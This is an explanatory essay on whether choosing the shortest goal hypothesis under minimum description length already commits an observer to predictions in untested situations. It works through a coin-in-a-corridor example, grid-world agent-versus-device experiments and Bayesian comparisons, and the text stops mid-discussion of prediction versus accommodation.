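# Whether minimum-description-length goal attributions already fix out-of-distribution predictions

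## What is a minimum-description-length goal attribution?

A minimum-description-length goal attribution is an inference about what an agent, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, is trying to achieve. An observer compares the goals that could account for a record of the agent's behaviour and attributes the one that gives the shortest complete description of that record. The method combines inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour, with the minimum description length principle, a rule from information theory for choosing between explanations of data.

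People attribute goals largely to predict behaviour. Someone who knows that a chess program plays to win can anticipate many of its moves without reading its code. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) starts from this link between goals and prediction but argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A more basic difficulty is that a record of behaviour usually fits more than one goal.

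### Many goals fit one record

Ng and Russell gave the problem its early formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They asked which reward function an optimally behaving agent is optimising. A reward function is a rule that scores what happens by how much it is worth to the agent. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which the observed behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that this set may be infinite. It always contains the reward function that gives everything the same score, because under that function all behaviour is equally good. It can also contain more than one substantive goal, because different goals can make the same behaviour optimal.

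Even with infinite data of the same kind, several reward functions typically remain consistent with the data, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) likewise start from the observation that perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function.

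So the observer needs another rule for choosing a goal. One candidate is compression, which has an unusually general theory behind it. The observer picks the goal that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the goal and then write down the record given that goal.

An observer who follows this rule ends up with a goal, such as "it wants the coin", that seems to bear on what the agent would do if someone moved the coin, even if nobody ever has. Two claims about this are easily confused, and neither has a standard name. The first, here called the commitment claim, is that choosing the shortest goal hypothesis already commits the observer to predictions about out-of-distribution situations, meaning situations that the record contains never or almost never. The way compression theorists talk gives some reason to expect this. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov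 Complexity*, for instance, treats theory formation in science as obtaining a compact description of past observations together with predictions of future ones.

The stronger redundancy claim is that testing the agent in those situations adds no independent criterion for choosing between goals, because the predictions already come with the choice. One can accept the commitment claim without accepting this one. For example, a forecaster who adopts a weather model is committed to its forecast for tomorrow, but tomorrow's weather may still be evidence against the model.

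### Policies, goals and planners

To compare goals by length, one must first turn each goal into a model that assigns probabilities to actions. The closest formal match in the literature is *Agents and Devices*, in which Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) set out to compute the probability that a given system is an agent.

A goal attribution starts with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here, a situation is the history of observations and actions so far. A policy describes only what the agent tends to do. The goal is represented by a reward function, also called a utility function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to that history. Because a reward function alone doesn't determine what the agent does, the hypothesis also includes a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and accounts for any irrationality.

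The planner that Orseau and colleagues use computes the expected sum of present and future rewards for each available action, with later rewards counting for less. It then takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The agent is perfectly rational when ε is zero, and when ε is 0.05 it takes a worse action once in twenty moves on average. The calculation also needs a model of the environment, which represents the agent's beliefs and may be wrong.

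A goal hypothesis is the whole package: a stated goal, with enough about beliefs and planning to yield action probabilities.

A goal describes some systems more briefly than a mechanism does. Orseau and colleagues contrast agents with "devices", systems that one describes directly by a table or formula from inputs to outputs. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws give its path directly, while "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the shape of the path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is much simpler to describe by the goal "it wants to win at Go" than by a mechanical description, which consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights.

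### Bits and probabilities

Code length is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis, or to state the data given a hypothesis. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third is irregular but contains about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it can be compressed by a constant fraction. A record of an agent that usually does the same thing resembles this third sequence.

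The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. It is only an ideal measure, because no program can find the shortest program for every sequence, and because the length depends on the programming language or universal computer chosen as the reference machine. Practical versions of the method therefore use narrower description languages in which one can compute the lengths.

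Code lengths and probabilities are two ways of writing the same thing. If a hypothesis gives the data probability P, then a code exists that states the data in

L = −log₂ P

bits, ignoring a rounding error of at most one bit. An outcome with probability one half costs one bit, an outcome with probability one quarter costs two, and an outcome with probability zero has infinite length. The conversion works in the other direction too, with P = 2^(−L). Behind it stands the Kraft inequality, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, restate for codes in which no codeword is the beginning of another: the sum of 2^(−L) over all possible outcomes cannot exceed one. Short codewords are scarce in the same way that high probabilities are. There are only two one-bit strings to hand out, just as at most two outcomes can each have probability one half.

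The correspondence is purely mathematical. Grünwald notes that someone can use a code without believing that the matching probability distribution, or any distribution, generated the data.

### The two-part code

Minimum description length, or MDL, selects the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

for the data D. L(H) is the number of bits that it takes to state the hypothesis. L(D|H) is the number of bits that it takes to state the data for someone who already has the hypothesis, which by the correspondence above equals −log₂ P(D|H). An elaborate hypothesis can fit the data closely and make L(D|H) small, but it pays for this in L(H). A crude hypothesis is cheap to state and leaves more of the data to spell out.

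Yang and colleagues describe the scheme as a message from Alice to Bob. Both already have the inputs, so Alice has to send only the labels. She first sends a hypothesis, and then the labels in the code that the hypothesis defines. Goal attribution fits this scheme well because Alice and Bob both already know the situations the agent faced, and the message has to convey only what the agent did in them.

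The observer must choose the code before seeing the record. Otherwise, as Grünwald notes, the observer can always design a code in which the single digit 1 stands for exactly the data that turned up, and such a code proves nothing.

### The corridor

Suppose an agent lives in a corridor with a coin at the right end, and moves either left or right at each step. An observer records 200 moves, 190 to the right and 10 to the left. This set-up simplifies CoinRun, a video game that researchers have used to study how trained agents generalise. The training distribution is the range of situations in which the behaviour was recorded and how often each occurred. Here the coin is at the right end in every situation.

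This example compares two hypotheses about an agent's goal. "Go right" takes 17 bits to state and "reach the coin" takes 20. We assume these lengths to make the arithmetic easy. Under either hypothesis, the agent follows its goal with probability 0.95 at each move, as in Orseau and colleagues' planner with ε = 0.05.

In the terms of *Agents and Devices*, "go right" could be described either as a habit, belonging to a device with a one-line table, or as the goal of an agent that values being further to the right. The calculations give the same results under both descriptions, as long as the description length stays at 17 bits and the action probabilities do not change.

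A move to the right has probability 0.95 and costs log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.074 bits. A move to the left has probability 0.05 and costs log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.32 bits. The whole record costs

190 × 0.074 + 10 × 4.32 ≈ 14.1 + 43.2 ≈ 57.3 bits.

The ten slips account for three quarters of the 57.3 bits. Because the coin is always on the right, a move to the right is also a move towards the coin, so "reach the coin" and "go right" give each of the 200 moves the same probability, and encoding the moves takes 57.3 bits under either hypothesis. The table also includes a plain list of the moves at one bit each and, for contrast, a "go left" hypothesis that also takes 17 bits to state.

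| Description of the record | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 17 | 57.3 | 74.3 |
| Reach the coin | 20 | 57.3 | 77.3 |
| Plain list of moves | none | 200 | 200 |
| Go left | 17 | 821.9 | 838.9 |

A description of 74.3 bits is more than 125 bits shorter than the plain list. By Grünwald's counting argument, the chance that 200 tosses of a fair coin would compress that far, under a code settled in advance, is below 2^(−125). The rule also rejects the constant reward function, which makes all behaviour optimal. If every action is equally good and the planner chooses evenly among the best actions, each move has probability one half. Any record of 200 moves then takes 200 bits, plus the bits needed to state the hypothesis, so the constant reward function compresses none of them.

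If the observer wrote the slips into the hypothesis, L(D|H) would shrink by 43 bits, but L(H) would grow by more. Saying which ten of the 200 moves went left takes about 54.3 bits, and saying that there were ten takes up to 7.7 more. If the rest of the hypothesis still needs 17 bits, the total rises to 79.

The figure of 0.95 exactly matches the observed frequency, which the observer could have known only in hindsight, so the description should also include the bits needed to state it. For well-behaved families of hypotheses, Grünwald's earlier paper *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length* (2000) puts the best precision for each parameter at about half of log₂ n bits, where n is the number of observations. For 200 moves this gives 3.8 bits, which can be counted as already included in the 17 and the 20. Orseau and colleagues instead average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, which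 would bring the description length of the moves to about 62 bits. With either method, the added length is the same for "go right" and "reach the coin", so it cannot help to choose between them.

### Three bits

The only remaining difference is in the lengths of the hypotheses themselves, and MDL selects "go right" because 17 is less than 20. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, MDL selects the one with the shorter description, which Grünwald describes as the method's version of Occam's razor. He treats the razor as a strategy for learning from limited data and rejects the idea that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

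The three-bit difference is weak grounds for preferring "go right", because it comes entirely from L(H), the length of the hypothesis. Grünwald calls the two-part code "crude" MDL because a hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. He prefers a refined version that drops L(H) and penalises a whole family of hypotheses by its richness, roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable hypotheses in it. This version seems to produce a tie in the corridor. With the error rate fixed at 0.05, each goal is a family with a single member, so the penalty is log 1 = 0 and both families score 57.3 bits.

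An observer can also make predictions without choosing a single hypothesis. The Solomonoff mixture, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, averages the predictions of all programs, giving a program of length L bits a weight of about 2^(−L). After each observation, every program gains or loses weight according to the probability it gave to what happened. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) says that the mixture is meant to predict as well as possible, whereas MDL is closer to identifying one hypothesis that explains the data. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the mixture is an ideal. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) goes through the proofs that no computable method can have its universal scope.

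Orseau and colleagues suggest putting Solomonoff's weights on reward functions as well. In the corridor, "go right" would then have weight 2^(−17) and "reach the coin" 2^(−20), a ratio of eight to one. Both give the record the same probability, so the ratio is still eight to one after 200 moves, and would be after two million with the coin in the same place. How heavily to weigh simplicity is also a choice. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) writes the weight as 2^(−λL), where λ is an adjustable constant, and setting λ to 2 would change the ratio to sixty-four to one. Orseau and colleagues propose setting λ to 2 in one version of their method to offset an unfair advantage for agents, whose description length leaves out the planning calculation, while a device's includes every computation it needs.

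### Distinguishing situations

If the coin is at the left end instead, the agent moves right with probability 0.95 under "go right" and left with probability 0.95 under "reach the coin". A distinguishing situation for two rival goal hypotheses is one in which they predict different actions. The training distribution contains none for this pair, so the 200 moves could not separate the two goals.

Observers who can create such situations are much better placed than those who can only watch. Citing Amin and Singh, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal: the observer sees everything relevant, the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design environments and watch the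 agent in them. These are strong assumptions, and an agent that makes one mistake in twenty moves violates one of them. Cao and colleagues allow for agents that choose somewhat randomly by adding a bonus for randomness to the problem. They prove that an observer can recover the agent's reward function, up to a constant, from its behaviour in sufficiently different environments that share that function. This result doesn't cover the corridor record, which comes from a single environment.

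## Does the shortest goal hypothesis say what the agent will do in new situations?

A goal hypothesis is a compressed policy, a program that takes a situation and returns a probability for each action. If the program returns probabilities for every possible situation, it also does so for situations nobody has recorded. This is the strongest form of the commitment claim. An observer who adopts "go right" in the corridor can run the program with the coin hypothetically moved to the left end and get the same 0.95 probability of a move to the right, without assuming anything more about new situations.

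MDL penalizes a hypothesis that matches the short hypothesis in the recorded situations but predicts something else elsewhere. Suppose the lights in the corridor were on throughout the 200 recorded moves. The hypothesis "go right, but turn back if the lights go out" then gives every recorded move the same probability as "go right" does. The clause about the lights takes extra bits to state and saves none, because it never applies to a recorded move. MDL therefore selects "go right", which predicts the same behavior in the dark corridor as in the lit one. MDL always rejects an exception that covers only unrecorded situations, unless the description language has a shorter phrase for the rule with its exception than for the rule alone.

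### Mazes and chessboards

*Goals and short descriptions*, a post on an AI alignment research forum, argues that stating an agent's goal means giving a short description of what the agent does across many environments. The post measures the description's length by K(π|D), the length of the shortest program that outputs the policy π when given D, the data about the environment, such as the map of a maze.

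A lookup table lists the action for each observation separately. If the table has no pattern, K(π|D) is roughly the number of possible observations, because the program has to contain every entry. In a maze with four possible moves, each entry takes two bits, so the table takes 200 bits for 100 squares and 20,000 bits for 10,000 squares.

The post contrasts the table with a policy of the form π = RL(p(D)). Here p is a program that reads the map and returns a reward function, and RL is a reinforcement learning procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. In the post's example, p gives every square the same small negative reward, except for the exit, which gets a reward of 1. All p has to do is recognise the exit. The policy then cannot take more bits than the two programs together, give or take a constant:

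K(π|D) ≤ length of RL + length of p + constant.

Neither program's length depends on the size of the maze. If the two programs took 500 bits together, the table would be shorter than the programs in the small maze and forty times as long in the large one. Similarly, a chess program that searches for a winning line needs no new code for a larger board, but a table needs a new entry for every new position.

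Any policy can take the form RL(r) for some reward function r, since r can reward exactly the actions in the policy's table. Such a reward function is about as long as the table, so it doesn't shorten the description of the policy. The post therefore compares the reward function's length with the size of the environment.

The post borrows an example from Rohin Shah in which two programs play noughts and crosses identically. One uses minimax, a search through possible continuations that assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible. The other follows a lookup table. If someone changes the rule for winning, the first program still wins and the second doesn't. An observer who had seen them play only under the old rule would select the same hypothesis for both. If that hypothesis were minimax, the observer would expect both programs to adapt and would be wrong about one of them. This is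 consistent with the commitment claim, which is only that choosing a hypothesis implies a prediction. Whether such predictions are likely to be true depends on the guarantees that come with compression.

Strictly, a policy for one maze doesn't contain any actions for another. To compare behaviour across environments, the post uses a function that takes an environment and returns a policy for it, and calls this closer to an "agent design" than to an agent. To predict behaviour in a new maze, the observer must attribute something like this to the agent and then supply the new map. The prediction depends on how p finds the exit. If the exit of the recorded maze is in the top right corner, "the top right corner" and "the square marked exit" pick out the same square. Both descriptions are short and work in mazes of any size, but they lead to different squares once the exit moves.

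A commenter on the post raises a related difficulty with a system like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. In the commenter's rough figures, the program that checks for checkmate takes 100 bytes, the code that trains the player takes 50,000, and the trained network takes a billion. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the player's complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, even if the training code has to run for a year to produce the network. The training code and the network describe the same player on the ordinary board but different players on a larger one, because the code would produce a player trained for the larger board, while the existing network has had no such training. An observer who selects the shorter description will predict the retrained player's moves, even if the actual player is the old network.

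The post compares p to a compressor, which picks out the data that matter for the goal, and RL to a decompressor, which expands those data into a full policy. A mistake in the goal can therefore cause arbitrarily large errors in the policy. The post raises this as a problem for designers of AI systems, but it also applies to observers. In the corridor, the two hypotheses differ by only three bits in length, yet an observer who picks the wrong one will predict the wrong move almost every time the coin is on the left.

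### Short policies without goals

The policy "always do A" is also very short, but few people would call it goal-directed. In the comments under *Goals and short descriptions*, the post's author accepts this objection and suggests that such an agent lacks robustness, because it does nothing to make sure it can still do A if something gets in its way. The author also suggests that its goal is too "local", since it concerns the agent's own output and not the world.

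The objection shows that a short description isn't enough for goal-directedness, but it doesn't affect the commitment claim. "Always do A" gives a prediction for every situation, just as "reach the coin" does. "Go right" is a policy like "always do A." Any program that covers new situations gives predictions about them, whether or not it mentions a goal.

Kosoy, as *Goals and short descriptions* notes, has proposed a definition of goal-directed intelligence that uses algorithmic complexity in a different way. It rules out "always do A" by requiring the policy to be much more complex than its goal. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g bits if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, by the standard of U and in the light of ζ, satisfies

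K(π′) ≥ K(U) + (complexity of ζ) + g.

Since the policy π does as well as itself, it must take at least g bits more to describe than its goal and beliefs together. "Always do A" takes only a few bits to describe, so its g can be no more than a few bits. A reward function that rewards whatever the agent does also gives a low g, because it takes about as many bits as the policy. A second version of the definition adds the time and memory that the policy needs, so a policy that is hard to compute counts as complex.

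This definition takes the agent's whole policy as given. "Does at least as well" refers to expected utility over every history that the beliefs allow, and a record of 200 moves contains only one of these. An observer who has only the record must decide what the agent would do in all the other histories before applying the definition, so the definition cannot supply those predictions. It also constrains behaviour less in situations that the beliefs treat as nearly impossible, because behaviour there hardly changes the expected utility.

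### What devices and agents predict without a record

Orseau and colleagues give formulas from which one can calculate predictions for unrecorded situations. They average over many possible devices to get a device mixture, M_d, and over many possible goals to get an agent mixture, M_g. Each mixture gives the recorded actions a probability. With equal prior weight on the two, the probability that the system is an agent is

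P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The experiment used a grid-world, a small computer-generated map divided into square cells. The map has walls and red, green, blue and magenta balloons in fixed places. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path the experimenter chooses. The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. The device mixture contains simple reactions to what is in front of the triangle.

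The results are negative log likelihoods, which are code lengths measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and a lower figure means the mixture compresses the path better.

| Path of the triangle | Device mixture | Agent mixture |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon by a long detour | 83.53 | 72.04 |

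A plain list of 25 moves in four directions takes 50 bits. For the circling path, the device mixture needs about 26 bits and the agent mixture about 54, so explaining the path by goals takes more bits than listing the moves. For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 nats corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. Although the detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, the agent mixture still did better.

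To see what the device mixture predicts next, one has to look at how it stores the record. It sorts situations into contexts, each made up of the triangle's last action and the kind of cell in front of it. There are four actions and six kinds of cell, hence 24 contexts. Within each context, the mixture averages over all possible probabilities for the four actions. If the triangle has been in a context T times and took a certain action k of those times, the formula in the paper implies that the probability of the same action next time is

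(k + 1) / (T + 4).

In a context that the triangle has never been in, both k and T are zero, and each of the four actions has probability 1/4. In one experiment, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps and met only eight of the 24 contexts, those with a wall or an empty cell in front. For the sixteen contexts with a balloon in front, the device mixture still gives each action probability 1/4. Its predictions become more definite quite quickly in contexts the triangle has already met. For example, the triangle went right all four times after moving up and ending up facing a wall, so the probability of going right the next time is 5/8.

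The agent mixture works from a plan. For each goal, Orseau and colleagues give a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon and 0 for everything else, and calculate the value of every action in every cell. This includes cells that the triangle has never entered, so each of them has a best action for each goal. How strongly the mixture expects that action depends on the agent's record of choosing well. Averaging over all error rates ε, as the paper does, gives the next best action a probability of

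(number of best actions so far + 1) / (number of actions so far + 2).

After 20 moves that were all best moves towards the magenta balloon, this is 21/22, or about 0.95. Suppose the magenta goal now has nearly all the weight and someone places the triangle in a distant cell where only one move is best. The agent mixture gives that move a probability of about 0.95. If the cell also puts the triangle in a new context, the device mixture gives the move a probability of 0.25.

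Devices can extend to new situations, as goals can. The wall-following device in the paper turns when there is a wall in front of it and otherwise carries on. This rule would also work in a maze of a different shape, since the triangle would meet the same contexts in other cells. A hypothesis's predictions for a new situation depend on which situations it treats as the same. In the corridor, a device whose contexts ignore the coin predicts a move to the right even when the coin is on the left. A device with a separate context for each position of the coin has no record for the left-hand position, so it gives each of the two moves a probability of one half.

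### Hypotheses that stop with the record

A short description of a record may not predict what comes next. The shortest program that prints the corridor record, whose length is the record's Kolmogorov complexity, halts after the 200th move and gives no 201st. One could still predict whichever next move gives the extended record the shortest description. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, proves that this method can fail badly. He constructs a universal programming language in which every string ending in 0 takes exactly one more bit to describe than the same string with its last bit changed to 1. In that language, the method always predicts 1, even after a million 0s.

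Hutter gets better results with monotone complexity, which uses the shortest program whose output begins with the data, whether or not the program halts. His "simple MDL" keeps running that program and takes its next output as the prediction. The commitment claim describes this procedure exactly, at least for sequences. But Hutter's programs only continue a sequence. To predict what an agent will do in a new situation, a program must take that situation, such as the coin being on the left, as input. Orseau and colleagues meet this requirement by defining a policy for all possible histories.

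Other versions of MDL allow hypotheses without such an input. In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, one kind of model is a program that lists a finite set of possible records, including the actual one. In the corridor, such a model could be "one of the sequences of 200 moves with exactly ten to the left". Stating the number ten and picking out the actual sequence takes about 62 bits, as it did when the observer wrote out the slips, whereas "go right" takes 74.3 bits in total. If the rest of the finite-set model took fewer than 12 bits to state, it would give the shortest description of the record but make no prediction about anything else.

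A program can also work in some situations and fail in others. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, allow for programs that never finish their calculation on some inputs, so the probabilities such a program gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. A program could give sensible probabilities when the coin is on the right but run forever when it is on the left. It would fit the 200 recorded moves as well as "go right" does, and MDL has no penalty for its failure elsewhere, so MDL would select it if it were shorter. The commitment claim therefore holds only if the observer restricts the hypotheses to those defined for every situation, and this restriction doesn't follow from preferring short descriptions.

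One can judge an explanation of behaviour by its accuracy, its simplicity and how much it predicts. The two-part code measures accuracy with L(D|H) and simplicity with L(H), but it has no term for how much a hypothesis predicts beyond the data. Even a hypothesis defined in every situation may predict very little in some of them. If someone removes the coin from the corridor, "reach the coin" makes both moves equally good and gives each a probability of one half, while "go right" still gives a move to the right a probability of 0.95. An observer could add the missing term by averaging accuracy over all the conditions the agent might face, but calculating it would require knowing how the agent behaves in them.

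### One hypothesis or a mixture

Even if every hypothesis is defined everywhere, the observer still has to decide how to turn the code lengths into a prediction. Poland and Hutter distinguish several ways. The static method selects the hypothesis with the shortest total description and predicts with it alone. They observe that much of machine learning works roughly this way, since people fit a model, such as a neural network, with some penalty for complexity and use only that model from then on. The commitment claim assumes the static method.

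The Bayes mixture, of which the Solomonoff mixture is one case, keeps all the hypotheses and averages their predictions. In the corridor, the ratio of eight to one gives "go right" a weight of 8/9 and "reach the coin" 1/9. With the coin now on the left, the probability of a step towards the coin is

8/9 × 0.05 + 1/9 × 0.95 = 0.15.

The static method gives the same step a probability of 0.05. The mixture assigns three times that probability to the agent going for the coin, although both methods use the same record and the same code lengths.

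Poland and Hutter's dynamic method is in between. For each possible next move, it finds the shortest description of the whole record with that move added, then compares the results. The shortest description uses "reach the coin" if the next move is towards the coin, and "go right" if the move is to the right. After rescaling so that the two probabilities sum to one, a step towards the coin has probability 1/9, or about 0.11.

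All three methods predict that the agent will probably go right, but only because there are two hypotheses. If there were nine different 20-bit goals, such as reaching the coin, reaching something yellow and reaching something round, all of which lead to the left when the coin is there, each would have an eighth of the weight of "go right", so together they would slightly outweigh it. The mixture would then give a move to the left a probability of about 0.53. The static method would still select "go right" because it is the shortest hypothesis, so its probability for a move to the left would stay at 0.05.

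Something similar happened in one of Orseau and colleagues' grid-world experiments, where the triangle changed its goal partway along its path. For part of the way, its movements were evidence against the magenta balloon but did not favour any one of the others, and the mixture did not single one out. An observer using the static method would have had to pick one of the remaining balloons, and so predict a route that the triangle's movements so far did not particularly support.

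## Is a test in new situations a separate criterion or only more data?

Suppose the observer in the corridor has settled on "go right" because it is three bits shorter than "reach the coin", and someone now offers to move the coin to the left end and watch what the agent does. According to the redundancy claim, this test cannot add a criterion for choosing between the two goals. The reasoning behind the claim needs four premises:

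1. The shortest goal hypothesis gives a probability for every action in every situation, recorded or not.
2. An observer who chooses that hypothesis therefore already has predictions for new situations and needs no further rule to get them.
3. A test in a new situation compares the agent's action with predictions of this kind.
4. Comparing an action with predictions one already has is not an independent ground for choosing between goals.

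It follows that tests in new situations add no independent criterion.

Premise 1 is the commitment claim, which holds as long as every hypothesis covers every situation. Premises 2 and 3 add little to it. Premise 4 is the problem, because an "independent" ground could be either a new rule or new evidence. The observer would weigh a new rule, such as "prefer goals that succeed in unfamiliar situations", against code length, but would apply the old rule to new evidence. The premise is plausible if it is about rules, since the comparison uses only the probabilities that the hypotheses already contain. It is false if it is about evidence, because the observer knows beforehand what each goal predicts but doesn't know what the agent will do.

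### One step towards the coin

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising beliefs in the light of data, shows how much the agent's action can change the choice. For two rival goals it takes the form

P(coin | data) / P(right | data) = [P(coin) / P(right)] × [P(data | coin) / P(data | right)],

where "coin" and "right" stand for the two goal hypotheses. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other.

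The lengths of 17 and 20 bits give prior odds of 8 to 1 for "go right". The 200 recorded moves have a likelihood ratio of one, so they don't change these odds. Now the coin is on the left, and the agent takes one step towards it. This step has a probability of 0.95 under "reach the coin" and 0.05 under "go right", so the likelihood ratio is 19. The new odds are 19/8, or about 2.4 to 1, for "reach the coin".

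The code lengths give the same result.

| Bits needed for | Go right | Reach the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis | 17 | 20 |
| The 200 recorded moves | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| One step towards the coin on the left | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 78.6 | 77.4 |

The same MDL rule that selected "go right" from 200 moves selects "reach the coin" from 201, and the only change is the added move. The description-length and Bayesian calculations have to agree, as Dowe, Gardner and Oppy explain in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* for minimum message length, a Bayesian relative of MDL. The length of a message that states a hypothesis and then the data is the negative logarithm of the product of the hypothesis's prior probability and the likelihood. Deciding how many bits each hypothesis takes therefore amounts to choosing a prior.

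If the agent had stepped to the right instead, the totals would have been 74.4 and 81.6 bits, and the odds for "go right" would have risen to 152 to 1. Before the test, the observer's mixture of the two goals gives a probability of 0.15 to a step towards the coin, which would overturn the choice. If the coin had stayed on the right, the probability of overturning the choice would be zero, however many moves the agent made. The observer can expect one step with the coin on the left to provide about 0.32 bits of information about which goal is correct.

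A test in a new situation can distinguish two goal attributions only if they predict different behavior there. Turning off the lights would take the agent outside its training distribution, but "go right" and "reach the coin" predict the same move in the dark, so the result couldn't favor either one.

One step is also weak evidence. An agent whose goal is to go right still slips on one move in twenty, and if it slips on the test step, the observer switches to the wrong goal. With three test steps, the observer switches only if at least two are towards the coin, which slips alone would cause about 0.7% of the time. Each net step towards the coin adds log₂ 19, or about 4.25, bits of evidence for the coin goal. A goal that took 40 bits more to state than its rival would need ten such steps in its favour to overtake it.

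The likelihood ratio of 19 assumes a known error rate of 0.05. When the rate is unknown, each goal becomes a class of hypotheses, one for each possible rate. Shiffrin, Chandramouli and Grünwald, in *Bayes Factors, Relations to Minimum Description Length, and Overlapping Model Classes*, compare two ways of scoring such classes. The Bayesian score sums prior times likelihood over the class, and the MDL score takes the largest such product. Each then corrects for how well the class would have scored on other possible data. They find that the two scores give qualitatively similar results when the classes don't overlap. The two goals here share only one member, an agent that errs half the time and so moves at random, and the record has practically ruled it out. If the observer averages over error rates as Orseau and colleagues do, then after the 200 moves the probability that the agent takes the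 best action on its next move is 191/202. The likelihood ratio drops from 19 to 191/11, or about 17.4, and the odds for "reach the coin" come to 2.2 to 1.

### Two goals of the same length

Suppose each goal takes 17 bits to state in the observer's language. Both totals are then 74.3 bits, so compression selects neither goal, as with the refined version of MDL. The redundancy argument fails because its first premise is false: there is no single shortest goal hypothesis to supply the predictions.

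With equal weights on the two goals, the mixture's prediction is not useful, because it gives a step to the left a probability of one half, the same as if the observer had never seen the agent. After a single step towards the coin, the totals are 78.6 and 74.4 bits and the odds are 19 to 1 for "reach the coin". The mixture then gives the next step towards the coin a probability of about 0.9.

An observer could break the tie before the test by some convention, such as taking the goal that comes first in the alphabet. This would give a definite prediction, but an arbitrary one. In a tie, only the test gives grounds for preferring one goal, even though the observer still applies only MDL. Someone who took "no independent criterion" to mean that the test could be skipped would have no reason to choose either goal.

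### A code length is a sum of predictions

A defender of the redundancy claim could reply that MDL already rewards successful prediction, so a separate reward for it would count the same success twice. There is something to this. Sterkenburg scores a predictor by its logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened next. The losses for a sequence of n outcomes add up as follows:

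−log₂ P(x₁) − log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = −log₂ P(x₁ … xₙ).

Each term on the left is the loss on one prediction made from the outcomes so far, and the right-hand side is the code length of the whole sequence. The two sides are equal because the probability of a sequence is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. This equality is called the chain rule for code length. The corridor record's code length of 57.3 bits under "go right" is therefore the total loss over 200 predictions.

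It also follows that the order in which the observer reads the data doesn't affect the total. If the error rate is fixed, each move adds either 0.074 or 4.32 bits wherever it comes. The total is also the same in either order when the observer learns the error rate along the way. Suppose the agent makes three moves with the coin on the right, and the observer starts with no idea how often it errs. If the moves are right, right, left, their probabilities are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4. If they are left, right, right, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The leftward move takes two bits to encode in the first sequence, where the observer expects it less after seeing two rightward moves, and one bit in the second. The probabilities multiply to 1/12 in both cases, so each sequence takes about 3.58 bits.

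In the same way, the observer could have read about the test before the 200 ordinary moves. After that one step, "reach the coin" would have led with 20.1 bits against 21.3. The 200 moves would then have added 57.3 bits to each total, so the final totals would still be 77.4 and 78.6.

The order in which the agent acts can matter, however, if the agent learns. Meeting the coin on the left early on might change how it behaves later, and swapping the two episodes would then produce a different record, with its own probability.

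The chain rule supports one half of the redundancy claim, that MDL needs no extra rule to reward prediction. It doesn't support the other half, since the sum includes only predictions that somebody has checked. Suppose the agent makes 20 moves with the coin on the left, 19 of them towards the coin. Encoding these moves takes 82.2 bits under "go right" and 5.7 bits under "reach the coin". An observer who treated the original choice of goal as final would leave this difference out of the sum.

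### Prediction and accommodation

According to the chain rule, a hypothesis gets the same credit for data whether the observer thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the data. Many philosophers of science have disagreed or wanted to add something to this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant.

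*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) gives the definitions that most recent authors use. A hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. It doesn't matter when the data were discovered. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but philosophers often say that general relativity predicted it, because Einstein apparently didn't use it to build the theory.

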